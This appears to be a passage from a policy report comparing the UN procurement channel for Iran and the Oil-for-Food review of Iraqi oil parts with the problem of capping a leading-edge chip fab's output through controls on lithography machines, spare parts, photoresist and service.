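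The withdrawal did far more damage to the trade itself. The United States reimposed its sanctions on 7 August and 5 November 2018 (van Oosterom, 2018, *Letter dated 11 December 2018 from the Security Council Facilitator*). The Washington Institute explained that much of the channel's trade would be open to US penalties from 5 November. Anyone supplying the nuclear programme would be dealing with organisations on US sanctions lists, such as the Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran. Commercial buyers might fall under the sanctions on Iran's energy, shipping, shipbuilding and car industries.

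A company could hold a valid letter of approval from the Security Council and still risk US penalties for making the sale. The US sanctions targeted sectors including Iran's car industry, the biggest customer in the first 16 proposals.

The Washington Institute saw some value in the channel and suggested that the United States exempt certain companies that used it. The suggestion covered only the work at Fordow and Arak and the exchange of enriched for natural uranium, which served non-proliferation directly. It did not cover commercial dual-use sales, which made up most of the channel's business.

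### Why states used the channel so little

US sanctions are the best explanation for the collapse in submissions after mid-2018. They fell from 13 in one half-year to five in the next, then two, then none. Iran's breaches began only in mid-2019, when submissions had already almost stopped, though the breaches probably made governments more cautious later.

Supplies for light-water reactors needed notification but no approval, so they allow a rough comparison with proposals, which did need approval. *Letter dated 16 December 2019 from the Security Council Facilitator* (Pecsteen de Buytswerve, 2019) records five such notifications in the second half of 2019. States sent eight in the second half of 2022 and three in the second half of 2023. They submitted no new proposals in any of those periods. In his December 2022 report to the UN Security Council, the Secretary-General welcomed the US decision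 that August to renew sanctions waivers for several nuclear projects, including Iran's light-water power plant at Bushehr.

At least some trade continued where the United States had agreed not to punish it. The waivers may not alone explain this, because the same suppliers also did not go through the working group's review. The waivers also covered Fordow and Arak, but states reported no supplies for either project in that half-year, so a waiver did not guarantee trade.

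The channel was already little used in 2016 and 2017, before the United States left the deal and reimposed sanctions in 2018. The Washington Institute partly attributed this to banks, which were reluctant to handle any business with Iran and even less willing to finance dual-use goods. An approval was of no use to an Iranian company that could not pay its foreign supplier.

Unfamiliarity probably also contributed. Albright and Stricker noted that a surprising number of countries have no effective export controls, so their companies and officials might not recognise an item that needed approval. The Council and the working group held briefings, and by December 2017 the Council's website on the resolution had recorded over 250,000 page views. Yet the number of states that had ever submitted a proposal rose only from four to five. Unfamiliarity may explain why so few countries took part, but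 not why those that did then stopped, since a government that knew how to apply in early 2018 still knew in 2019.

The delay looks like a weaker explanation, because the average processing time hardly changed while submissions rose and then collapsed. It was just under 49 days in December 2017, just under 51 in June 2018 and 50 in December 2019. Some buyers may have gone elsewhere instead of waiting seven weeks, and these figures would not include them. But Albright and Stricker complained that reviews were too fast. Officials told them each national agency typically had one to five days to look at a proposal.

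Iran may simply not have needed much. None of the reports estimates how many listed items Iranian companies wanted to buy. The proposals involving goods that Germany had previously refused suggest some pent-up demand in 2016 and 2017. For later years, the effects of weak demand and sanctions are hard to separate, because US sanctions on the car industry would have made it harder for the industry to invest in any new machines.

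### Purchases outside the channel

Iranian buyers may also have kept using their old methods. According to the Washington Institute, Iranian companies struggled to win over foreign banks and suppliers even under the deal, so they never gave up the networks they had built to evade sanctions. Those networks were one reason banks and suppliers stayed away.

In April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the UN Secretariat that between May 2016 and December 2017 it had seized four shipments bound for Iran. According to the Washington Institute, they contained pieces of tungsten, a mass spectrometer, capacitors and a titanium rod. Soon afterwards the United States told the UN that Iran had illicitly obtained aluminium alloys and carbon fibre. The UN did not name the supplier countries but said they had begun a review.

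Whether these were breaches depends on the items' exact specifications, because the NSG lists cover capacitors and titanium rods only if they meet certain technical limits. Under the channel's rules, the exporting government decided whether an item met those limits. In the cases that the Washington Institute described, the governments making the allegations had classified the goods themselves. Their reports are good grounds for suspicion, but they are not independent findings that the items needed approval.

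The Secretariat could examine seized goods when a government invited it. In 2022 its staff travelled to Britain to inspect cruise missile parts that the Royal Navy had seized south of Iran. They compared the designs and part numbers with those of earlier finds, identified the makers of several components, and asked one maker when it had exported its sensors. They told the Council that the parts resembled others of Iranian origin. Missile parts and the procurement channel came under separate sections of the resolution, but the case shows the kind of evidence the Secretariat could offer.

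The UN Secretariat's authority to investigate was in dispute. When the United States asked it in October 2022 to investigate alleged Iranian drone deliveries to Russia, Russia and Iran replied that Resolution 2231 gave it no power to do so, according to the United Nations. Albright and Stricker had reported in 2017 that governments were sharing too little information with the Secretary-General and that he had trouble getting access to intercepted goods.

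In a letter of 1 June, Iran's UN ambassador responded to the 2018 allegations by saying that the exporting state was responsible for seeking approval. He encouraged the Secretariat to address the "lack of awareness" among some governments. The rules did require the exporter to apply. The Washington Institute called the letter brazen, because Iran had insisted on that arrangement during the negotiations and could have refused any listed goods that arrived without approval.

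Albright and Stricker also pointed out that Iran could ask any foreign supplier for controlled goods without telling the Joint Commission. They knew of at least two cases in which Iran's atomic energy organisation sought sensitive items beyond its needs and a government stopped the sale before it reached the channel. The deal had no procedure for making Iran return the goods if a less careful government let such a sale through.

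This evidence doesn't show how much Iran bought outside the channel. The four Emirati seizures cover about twenty months in one transit country, and successful smuggling doesn't appear in UN reports. Such purchases probably explain some of the missing proposals, but sanctions fit the timing better. Iran had bought this way for decades, and if it did so more after 2018, the return of sanctions would have been a large part of the reason.

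### What critics and defenders made of it

Albright and Stricker thought the channel was potentially valuable but badly run, and their strongest complaint was about checks after delivery. By 2017 they had found no reported case of a government visiting Iran to check how something it had supplied was being used, though governments may have made such visits without announcing them. They recommended refusing applications by default unless the buyer had no military links and someone would check the goods in Iran. They also wanted every member of the working group to have the right to make those checks.

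Officials from governments in the deal blamed Russia for several other weaknesses. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse an export, so that a buyer cannot just try the next country. Russia reportedly proposed deleting the records of all past refusals concerning Iran. In a trial run in December 2015, Iran argued, with Russian support, that sales to its military were outside the working group's remit. Russia also opposed a compulsory electronic application form. The officials were anonymous and came from rival governments, so they are hardly neutral, but the Security Council's website did continue to offer only an optional form, submitted by email.

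In the report that Sekeris forwarded, the participants defended the channel as "a transparency and confidence-building instrument" that allowed trade while keeping it consistent with the deal. The claim has some merit even with only 52 proposals, because each one gave all the participants a named buyer, a location and a declared use to compare with what they already knew. The approval requirement also helped outside the channel by making unapproved shipments, such as those the Emirates seized, suspect for that reason alone.

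Outsiders cannot test how well the reviews worked because the applications are confidential. Iran did keep within its limits during the channel's busiest years, and in November 2018 the IAEA was still reporting no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at Natanz. But inspectors established that count by checking the site, and the channel deserves only part of the credit for the absence of any known secret plant.

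The channel did not stop Iran from openly breaking the limits. The IAEA estimated that by October 2022 Iran's stock of enriched uranium was about 18 times the agreed maximum, and in November it reported that Iran planned to install more centrifuges at Natanz. States submitted no proposals to the channel in the half-year that included those months. Iran must therefore have relied on what it already had, what it could make itself, or what it bought outside the channel, and the UN reports do not show how much came from each.

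### The list update that stalled

When the NSG revised its control lists, the Council had to adopt the new version before it applied to Iran. The Council did this on 1 August 2017, according to Cardi, but the next attempt stalled.

On 15 November 2019, Pecsteen de Buytswerve told the Council that the IAEA had published newer versions of both lists, and proposed that the Council adopt them. A week later one member placed a hold on the proposal until it had consulted further with him and the Secretariat. He did not name the member or give its reasons.

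His report also mentions an outright objection, but it concerned the list of people and organisations under UN sanctions. One Council member suggested factual and technical corrections to the list, another objected, a third had concerns, and the corrections were not adopted.

The hold on the control lists seems to have lasted. Facilitators' reports in December 2022 and Frazier's a year later still cited the versions adopted in 2017. This suggests that the channel was using lists at least one revision out of date, though the evidence is indirect because officials may copy reference numbers from one report to the next. If the NSG had added an item in 2019, a state could have supplied it without approval unless that state thought the catch-all applied. One of the fifteen Council members could freeze the lists for every exporter, apparently for years, although the practical harm was probably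 small because there were so few applications by then.

### The end of the channel

According to the UN, the snapback of September 2025 closed the channel three weeks before it was due to lapse. The working group had no pending applications in May, so the closure probably didn't interrupt any.

Russia and China deny that the snapback was lawful, and the argument over procedure began well before 2025. In October 2023 France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which later started the snapback, kept sanctions that were due to end under the JCPOA. According to Frazier, they told the Security Council that Iran had repeatedly broken its commitments and that they had exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. Iran answered that it was only responding to the American withdrawal. Russia said that nobody had ever properly triggered the dispute procedure, because of gaps in the rules that had come to light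 in 2020. If Russia was right, the Europeans had not completed a step that the JCPOA called for before a government took its complaint to the Council.

The disagreement over the snapback has continued since the channel ended. Governments that accept the snapback consider themselves bound by the older sanctions, while those that reject it can treat the restrictions in Resolution 2231 as having expired on schedule in October 2025. Under either view, the working group in Vienna no longer has proposals to review. A company that wants to sell Iran a listed machine tool today will hear different accounts of UN law from different governments. There are also no independent UN monitors to report on the sale, since Russia and China ended the monitoring mandate in September 2026.

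## Spare parts for Iraq's oil industry, a UN approval system with thousands of contracts

The Iranian channel handled 52 proposals in almost eight years, too few to show how case-by-case approval would work for a busy industry. The United Nations had already run a much larger system for Iraq, the Oil-for-Food Programme. In about a year and a half, the programme received 2,043 contracts for oil-industry parts, in addition to those for food, medicine and other civilian goods.

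The Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Concern about the effect on ordinary Iraqis led to an agreement in May 1996 that let Iraq sell oil again. Buyers paid into a UN-controlled account at a French bank, and Iraq could spend the money only on goods the UN had approved. *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005) reports that Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil this way by 2003 and bought from about 5,700 suppliers. Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, led the inquiry that the UN set up in 2004 after allegations of corruption in the programme.

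### How the 661 Committee reviewed contracts

The programme ran in phases of about six months. For each phase, Iraq drew up a plan of what it wanted to buy, and the UN Secretary-General had to approve it. An Iraqi ministry then chose a supplier and signed a contract. The supplier's government sent the contract to the UN's Office of the Iraq Programme, where customs experts checked the paperwork and price, then wrote a report for the 661 Committee.

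This committee, named after the resolution that imposed the sanctions, included all fifteen Security Council members and acted only by consensus. A contract was approved if no member objected within two days for food or medicine, or seven days for other goods. On paper, this was much faster than the Iranian channel, whose members had 20 working days.

But any member of the Committee could place a contract on hold indefinitely. An Iraqi contract could remain on hold for more than a year without the Committee approving or refusing it. In the Iranian channel, an objection normally led to a refusal within weeks, so the exporter at least got an answer.

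Most members didn't have the staff to read every contract. Officials from the Netherlands, Norway and Syria told Volcker and colleagues that their countries had never placed a hold. The United States and the United Kingdom examined everything, and Germany and Japan also looked closely when they were on the Committee. A Portuguese official thought the Americans and British placed holds on so many contracts because only they had the resources to screen them. A Dutch official suspected the United States of exaggerating its dual-use concerns in the hope of "regime change".

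After approval, the supplier shipped the goods to one of four entry points, where inspectors hired by the UN certified their arrival. The bank could pay only after this certification, so a supplier who sent the goods elsewhere risked not getting paid. The Iranian channel had no similar requirement.

### The allowance for oil parts

The UN at first refused to let Iraq spend its oil revenue on its oil industry, but changed its position because Iraq could not pump enough oil to pay for the relief goods. In February 1998 the Security Council raised the limit on Iraq's oil sales from $2 billion to $5.256 billion per phase. Iraq replied that it could not guarantee sales at that level even with the parts and repairs it needed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Purchase of Oil-Production Equipment* (1998). Six oil experts had visited Iraq in March to assess its capacity.

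In June 1998 the UN Security Council, in *Resolution 1175 (1998)*, allowed Iraq to spend up to $300 million on oil parts and equipment. The Council renewed this allowance for each phase and doubled it to $600 million in March 2000. The 661 Committee, or experts it appointed, were to approve the contracts against a list of parts for each project.

For about eighteen months, until the Security Council lifted the limit on oil sales in December 1999, Iraq had both a ceiling on oil exports and an allowance for parts. A capped fab might need a similar pair of limits, but Iraq's parts were meant to help raise exports to the ceiling. The UN enforced the ceiling separately, by approving oil sales and inspecting tankers' cargoes. The allowance was set in dollars, so it didn't limit how much oil a given set of parts could help produce.

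The allowance also did not guarantee the money to buy oil parts, because the same oil revenue had to cover food and other relief goods. The United Nations reported that low oil prices late in 1998 left about $1.98 billion for all of these, when the full plan needed $3.1 billion.

The Council wanted observers to follow the parts after they arrived. It had already asked the Secretary-General to ensure that spare parts and dual-use items were used for their authorised purpose, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Increases Iraq's Oil Exports to $5.256 Billion* (1998). Weapons inspectors also monitored goods on a separate dual-use list, the "1051 list". These checks affected approvals as well, and the United Kingdom put several contracts for laboratory solvents on hold because it wanted to know how observers would track the solvents.

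### How the holds accumulated

The following table shows how much was on hold. All but the last two figures come from a statement by the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, *United Nations Office of the Iraq Programme Oil for Food* (1999), a weekly UN update from early 2000, and an answer by the British minister Peter Hain in Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament. The last two are from UN News, in *Iraq* (apparently 2001) and *Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved* (2002).

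| Date | Oil-part contracts on hold | All contracts on hold |
|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | 115, worth $45 million | not stated |
| January 2000 | 495, worth $289 million | 1,011, worth about $1.55 billion* |
| November 2000 | not stated | $2.2 billion |
| May 2001 | not stated | $3.7 billion |
| July 2002 | not stated | 2,141, worth $5.39 billion |

\* Calculated by adding the published totals for oil parts and humanitarian goods.

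By January 2000, the 2,043 contracts for oil spare parts were worth $1.12 billion. The Committee had approved 969 of them, worth $483 million. Almost a quarter were on hold, and the rest were neither approved nor on hold.

The British government told Parliament in February 2001 that the Committee had approved 82% of contracts of all kinds and that the United Kingdom put only about 2% on hold (Hansard, 2001). But the value of contracts on hold could grow even when members were releasing some. In one week in May, the Committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and placed another 24, worth $238 million, on hold. A single contract for the electricity sector accounted for more than half of the $238 million.

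### Did the holds damage oil production?

The best evidence that they did is a United Nations (2000) report from March of that year. Six experts had spent two weeks at Iraqi wells, refineries, pipelines and loading platforms. They found that only about $250 million of the $900 million in parts allowed over three phases had arrived. Iraq had raised production to 3 million barrels a day by November 1999 without most of the parts it had ordered. Production had since fallen by about 10%, and the experts expected it to fall another 5% to 15% a year unless deliveries sped up immediately.

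Small items often held up large repairs. One contract for drill bits had been on hold since July 1999 because the United States wanted specifications for the nozzles. The southern oil company had drilled no new wells in three phases because it had no wellheads, and the valves for them were on hold. On the northern export route, Iraq had the pipe to replace a leaking section but not the earth-moving machines to lay it. A second pipeline beside the first needed a metering station, which was also on hold. The experts noted that repairing one line without equipping the other would waste money.

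The experts also criticised reviewers for holding whole contracts over one or two items, and for giving reasons as vague as "dual usage concern". Reviewers sometimes changed the reason after Iraq had answered the original question, or held parts that they had approved in an earlier phase. The experts wanted the Office of the Iraq Programme to investigate a delay after three months at most, and to cancel the contract if the hold was unlikely to end. They also wanted it to tell Iraq which items were causing the hold, so that Iraq could order the rest.

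The damage also had other causes. In 1998 the experts had warned that a sharp rise in output without new parts would harm the oil reservoirs, but Iraq raised output anyway. Power cuts also stopped the refineries, and some sites were badly maintained. The held contracts were worth less than half of the $650 million in parts that had not arrived, so holds do not explain most of the shortfall. The Iraqi oil companies that the experts visited had chosen which holds to document as the most damaging, and they had an interest in getting them lifted. Still, the experts had seen the equipment's condition for themselves, and their explanation of how a missing valve or chemical stops a well is convincing.

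The main defence of the holds was that the goods could help Iraq make weapons. Hain told Parliament that British holds were mostly temporary, and that officials placed them because the goods had possible weapons uses or because basic information was missing. He added that Iraqi bureaucracy was reportedly delaying $1.1 billion of goods the Committee had already approved.

Some of the contracts do look worrying. The United States put contracts for well-treatment chemicals on hold because it thought some of the chemicals could be used to develop the nerve agent sarin. It also held contracts for explosive charges used to open wells, because the charges contained a military explosive. The United Kingdom linked two common solvents to another nerve agent, VX. Oil companies use all these products, so Iraq could easily have wanted them for the purpose it declared.

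Volcker and colleagues later found that civilian ministries, including agriculture and transport, had bought goods for the defence ministry, the military-industry ministry and the intelligence service. These goods were most often vehicles, especially trucks. The fear of diversion was therefore reasonable, but those trucks had passed the UN's review. The finding doesn't show whether the oil parts on hold would also have been diverted.

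### The change of May 2002

The Council first tried to reduce the work by exempting safe goods. From December 1999 it provided for "green lists" of items that no longer needed the Committee's approval, and these later included some oil parts. The Committee still reviewed all other goods, which made up most contracts.

In May 2002 the Council reversed this rule. Under Resolution 1409, civilian goods could enter Iraq without the Committee's approval unless they were on a Goods Review List of items with possible military uses. The Office of the Iraq Programme received each contract, and experts from the UN weapons inspectorate and the IAEA checked it against the list. If they found nothing listed, approval was automatic; otherwise, the Committee decided only on the listed items. According to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002), applications had a ten-day technical evaluation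 before going to the weapons experts.

The reform was partly a political bargain. The United States wanted to ease civilian trade and stop Iraq's smuggling through neighbouring countries, while France, Russia and China wanted to ease sanctions much further. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), Iraq's neighbours refused to restrict their trade, so the Council adopted only the part that helped civilian imports.

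The Council could also update the new list. In December 2002 it voted 13 to none, with Russia and Syria abstaining, to change the entries for biological, chemical and missile-related goods, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme* (2002). In the Iranian channel, by contrast, one Council member's hold in 2019 apparently kept the lists out of date for years.

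The inspectors began checking the old backlog against the list in July 2002. The first contracts they released contained no listed items. The Office of the Iraq Programme predicted that the new procedure would clear the holds in the coming months. Most of the $5.39 billion still on hold that July had been held under the old rules, so the total is weak evidence of how well the new ones worked. The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 ended the trial after less than a year.

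The number of approvals would also have been a poor guide to what Iraq had received. After the invasion, American auditors examined 759 contracts worth $6.9 billion that the UN had approved and funded but whose goods had not yet been delivered. The Defense Contract Audit Agency and Defense Contract Management Agency (2003) said these were 10% of such contracts by number and 60% by value, which implies about 7,600 contracts worth $11.5 billion in all. Some of the goods were probably still being made.

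### What the reviewers missed

While the Committee was disputing items such as nozzles and solvents, Iraq was taking money from the programme through its suppliers. From August 2000 it demanded a kickback, usually at least 10%, on contracts for goods. The supplier raised its price to cover the kickback, collected the inflated price from the UN account, and then returned the difference to Iraq through banks in Jordan or Lebanon, front companies, or embassies that took cash.

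Some companies disguised the kickback as a fee for after-sales service or training. These fees are hard to check because an official can look up the price of a pump more easily than the proper cost of maintaining it. Volcker and colleagues calculated that kickbacks and false transport charges on goods brought Iraq at least $1.6 billion, compared with $229 million from illegal surcharges on oil.

The UN had some warning, because the United Kingdom raised the matter in the Committee in December 2000 and asked the Office of the Iraq Programme for a report in early 2001. The office replied that it had received no formal complaints. The Committee's rules did not oblige it to investigate such allegations, and its members disagreed about what to do. In a statement published by ReliefWeb, the inquiry blamed the Secretary-General and his deputy for not making sure that critical evidence reached the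 Committee.

The fraud happened because Iraq chose its own suppliers and some companies were willing to pay kickbacks, and thousands of contracts gave Iraq thousands of chances to ask for them. Reading more applications would probably not have stopped it, since the kickbacks were in side agreements that the reviewers never saw. In a system of this size, some officials need to track payments and deliveries independently of those who decide whether a part is dangerous.

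Another lesson from the holds is that an approval body handling thousands of orders needs a short list of items that require a decision, and a deadline for each decision. It should also be able to release the harmless parts of an order while it examines the rest. Without these rules, a reviewer who is unsure can delay a repair for a year without refusing the order.

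## What a leading-edge fab must keep buying, and how supply limits its output

The UN's oil experts could trace a stopped well in Iraq to a missing valve or chemical. Officials who wanted to cap a fab's output by limiting its supplies would have the harder task of predicting how many chips it would make with what they let it buy. For a leading-edge fab, which makes the most advanced chips, the main purchases to consider are lithography machines, spare parts, photoresist and service.

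### The capacity formula

If lithography is the slowest step in a fab, this formula gives the fab's output:

wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × share of time in use × hours per month ÷ exposures per wafer

"Wafers per hour" here counts single exposures. Each wafer returns to the machines for every new layer, so the formula divides by the number of exposures.

Take a fab with ten EUV machines. ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, told investors that the model it mostly sold in 2025 exposes 220 wafers an hour, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. A month has about 730 hours. Suppose the machines are in use 80% of the time and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. These last two figures are assumptions, and the real ones differ between fabs and between products. The fab's output is then

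10 × 220 × 0.8 × 730 ÷ 20 = 64,240, or about 64,000 wafers per month.

The next table changes one term at a time.

| Change to the ten-machine fab | Wafers per month | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64,240 | – |
| One more machine | 70,664 | 10% |
| In use 90% of the time, up from 80% | 72,270 | 12.5% |
| 16 exposures per wafer, down from 20 | 80,300 | 25% |

In this example, better maintenance adds more output than an eleventh machine would. A fab can also reduce its EUV exposures by printing some layers with DUV machines. Officials who counted only EUV machines would miss this, and would also miss fabs that have none. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), Chinese fabs probably run more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines, and Huawei gets its Ascend AI chips from this older equipment through repeated exposures. For a fab without EUV machines, the formula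 should use the number and speed of its DUV machines and a higher number of exposures per wafer.

The formula gives only the capacity of the lithography machines. If the etching machines are slower, extra lithography capacity produces no extra wafers until the fab buys more etchers. An inspector would therefore need similar figures for the other main types of machine.

The four inputs affect different terms of the formula. The timings in this table are rough estimates based on how a fab uses each input.

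| Input | Term it affects | How often a fab needs it | How long it keeps | How soon output falls without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New machines | Number of machines | When the fab expands or changes technology | Years | It doesn't fall, but growth stops |
| Spare parts | Share of time in use | Continually, at irregular intervals | Years for most parts | At once if a vital part fails and there is no spare, otherwise gradually |
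| Photoresist | Total exposures | Continually, in step with production | Months | When the stock runs out or expires |
| Service and upgrades | Share of time in use, wafers per hour | Every day for service, occasionally for upgrades | Nobody can store an engineer's time | Gradually, or within days of a serious fault |

### New machines

A fab can buy EUV machines only from ASML, which itself depends on other suppliers. Only Zeiss, a German optics company, can make the mirrors, according to TechSpot. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, four of them a newer type that prints finer patterns, according to *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report. In its second-quarter results (ASML, 2026), the company reported capacity for around 65 standard machines in 2026 and planned to add 30% for 2027, which would make about 85. *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse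 Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a standard machine at around $180 million and the newer type at about $380 million.

With so few sales a year, an approval body could examine each one for months. The buyers are also easy to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, argues that a fab for the most advanced AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. It still recommends denying transfers of chipmaking equipment to anyone outside an agreement.

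Refusing a fab a new lithography machine affects its output only after a long delay. Heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that chips from a new production line go on sale more than a year after the lithography machine arrives. A machine delivered just before a cap took effect would therefore still be adding to output a year later. Negotiators would have to decide whether to count machines that a fab had received but not yet started using.

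Fabs could also stock up on machines while a cap was being negotiated, which would probably take months or years. ASML legally sped up its shipments of some DUV machines to China before new controls on them took effect, according to a Bloomberg report in the Hindustan Times, *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip*.

ASML's position may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers in China had built a prototype EUV machine, according to News.at's *Hat China die wichtigste Maschine der Welt ergattert?*. The prototype had made no working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for those in 2028, but most experts thought a usable machine could take another decade. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also called serious Chinese competition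 unlikely. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though he added that restrictions on ASML's sales give China a stronger motive to catch up.

Gilli and colleagues give a technical reason to expect slow progress. Each part of an EUV machine has to work to extremely fine tolerances while the parts around it give off heat and vibration. ASML and its suppliers learned to manage this through decades of testing and failure, and much of what they know is not written down.

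### Spare parts and modules

An EUV machine has over 100,000 components, or roughly 700,000 counting the parts inside its subsystems, according to Gilli and colleagues. They come from about 5,000 suppliers, including the German company Trumpf, which makes the lasers. Most of these suppliers build parts to ASML's specifications, and the fab gets those parts through ASML. An approval body could therefore deal mainly with one exporter, although a determined buyer might approach the suppliers directly.

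Some parts of the light source need regular replacement. Its laser hits tin droplets about 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma far hotter than the surface of the sun. Some of the tin lands on the nearest mirror, which reflects less light as the tin builds up. Other parts last for years and then fail without warning.

ASML's published sales figures are a poor guide to how many parts a fab uses. The company earned €8.2 billion from "service and field options" in 2025, but that total covers maintenance and upgrades for all its machine types, so dividing it by the number of EUV machines would not show how much was spent on each. An approval body would need the maintenance records of individual machines to judge whether an order was reasonable.

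A fab can keep most parts on a shelf for years, but it is hard to know which ones to keep, since a complete set of spares for one machine would amount to a second machine. A fab that needed a part it didn't have could take it from another machine. In the ten-machine example, this would reduce output by a tenth, about 6,400 wafers a month, but would keep the other nine machines from losing time to the same fault. A larger fab could do this for longer before its output fell far, so the same refusal would hurt a small fab more.

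Requiring the fab to return each broken module before it gets a new one could help officials keep count. The fab could not then build up a secret stock by reporting failures that never happened. This would not work for parts that wear away or break up in use.

### Photoresist

A small group of Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical, supply most of the EUV photoresist that fabs have accepted for mass production, according to Gilli and colleagues. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, makes essentially all the machines that coat wafers with the photoresist and develop it.

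A fab cannot easily switch to another brand of photoresist. The photoresist has to print fine, smooth lines without needing too much light, and improving one of these qualities can worsen another. It must also give off very little gas, because the gas can dirty the optics of a $180 million lithography machine. Engineers therefore test a new photoresist with the machine and all the steps around it before using it in production. For the approval body, this means a fab cut off by its usual supplier can't buy from a rival the following week.

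The fab needs only small volumes of photoresist. The example fab makes about 1.28 million EUV exposures a month. If each took one coating of 2 millilitres, an assumed figure, the fab would use about 2,600 litres a month. Six months' supply would be roughly 15,000 litres, which would fit in one or two refrigerated shipping containers, so officials could not count on a hidden stock being large enough to notice.

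A better safeguard is that photoresist expires. If its shelf life is six months, for example, even a fab with an enormous stock would have no fresh photoresist six months after the last delivery. Running at half speed would not extend this, because the unused bottles would expire on the same date. The fab might keep using old photoresist and accept more defects. The shelf life also limits how much photoresist a fab could usefully stockpile while deliveries continued.

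Photoresist deliveries are still only a rough measure of output. A fab that learned to apply a thinner coat, or to waste less, could process more wafers with the same deliveries. A more sensitive photoresist needs less light, so the machine can expose each wafer in less time. Switching to one can therefore increase the number of wafers the machine processes, and an official who checked only the number of litres would not notice.

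New products could also fall outside a supply limit. Gilli and colleagues list Lam Research, an American toolmaker, among the companies developing alternatives to the Japanese products. Lam's version goes onto the wafer as a vapour, so a limit in litres of liquid would not cover it. The NSG's lists for Iran had similar gaps.

### Service, software and upgrades

ASML has roughly 10,000 support engineers working inside its customers' fabs, in twelve-hour shifts, day and night. According to Gilli and colleagues, an engineer trains for almost a year in Taiwan, the United States and Germany before working on a machine alone. In one account they cite, an engineer felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose that would have stopped the whole machine if it had burst.

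The machines need constant adjustment and depend on ASML's software. A fab's staff can learn some of the routine work by watching, and they would probably keep the machines going for a while without ASML, but with more stoppages and worse results. In the example, if the machines were in use 60% of the time instead of 80%, output would fall by a quarter, to about 48,000 wafers a month. Nobody can predict how long that decline would take, because it depends on which faults occur and how much the staff have learned.

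Service also includes upgrades, which raise output. According to Equibles' transcript of the investors' call, ASML's machines processed 160 wafers an hour before the latest improvement and 220 after it. With ten machines, the example fab would make 46,720 wafers a month at the old speed and makes 64,240 at the new one, an increase of 37.5%. To gain as much at the old speed, it would have to buy four more machines.

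The two speeds compare versions of the machine, and upgrading a machine already in a fab may add less than the full difference. But ASML reports "a significant number" of such upgrades to its current main EUV model in its 2025 accounts, enough to shift a substantial part of its EUV income from machine sales to the service total. The service total grew by 26% that year, compared with 12% for machine sales, though ASML also attributes the service growth to a larger installed base and heavier use of the machines. Tracking machine sales alone would have missed some of the growth in fabs' capacity.

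If a cap only counts machines, it is therefore quite easy to raise output without breaking the rules. The JCPOA avoided this problem with centrifuges by allowing Iran to replace a broken one only with the same model. A similar rule would be harder to apply to lithography machines, because one software update may both correct a fault and make the machine faster, and the same engineer may install both spare parts and upgrades. The agreement would have to record each machine's speed as well as its serial number, and someone would have to check the speed again after major work.

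### From wafers to AI chips

Even a perfectly enforced limit on wafers would leave the number of AI chips uncertain. That number also depends on how many wafers the fab uses for AI chips, how many chips fit on each wafer, and what share of those chips work (the yield).

Suppose the example fab uses a tenth of its wafers, about 6,400 a month, for large AI chips. If 60 chips fit on a wafer and half of them work, it produces 192,000 good chips a month. If its engineers raise the yield to 75%, it produces 288,000. If the yield stays at 50% but the fab uses all its wafers for AI chips, it produces 1.9 million. These inputs are all assumptions, but they show how a fab could make ten times as many AI chips with roughly the same supplies by switching its other production to AI chips.

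Yields usually improve as engineers gain experience with a new process, so a fab's output of working chips is likely to rise during an agreement even if nobody tries to cheat. Negotiators could lower the wafer limit over time to compensate. But fabs treat their yields as trade secrets and would have a reason to understate them.

A limit on the number of chips would push companies towards larger ones. If designers halve the size of a chip, a wafer produces more than twice as many good chips, since each defect spoils a smaller piece of silicon, but each chip does less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten mention total processing performance, a measure of how much computing a chip can do, as a possible unit for agreements on AI. Setting the limit in this unit would remove the incentive, but officials would then need to examine the design of each chip.

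Officials can learn little about a fab's product mix from its supply records. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced processors, uses EUV machines to make chips for both Apple and Nvidia. A delivery of photoresist looks much the same whether the fab will use it for phone chips or AI chips. Officials could learn more from masks. Each mask carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and each chip design needs its own set. Only two or three companies make the blank plates for EUV masks, according to Gilli and colleagues. Officials could use purchases of blanks to estimate how many designs a fab is preparing. But the fab can use a mask for thousands of wafers, so to work out the product mix, an inspector would have to see which masks were in the machines and how often.

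AI chips could also be counted elsewhere in the supply chain. Most of the advanced ones need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Someone must then package the memory with the processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC dominates this work too. They want to track each AI chip from the fab, through testing and packaging, to the data centre. This would measure AI chips directly, while supply limits would mainly help show that nobody was making many more wafers than they declared.

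### ASML's record of its machines, and the 2026 dispute

The formula starts with the number of machines, so a cap would depend on knowing where they all are. ASML claims to know this for EUV. In a document it circulated in Washington in spring 2026, ASML counted 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 that customers had decommissioned. None of them were in China. According to the Hindustan Times, ASML wrote that it automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity" and that customers cannot move a machine without its help.

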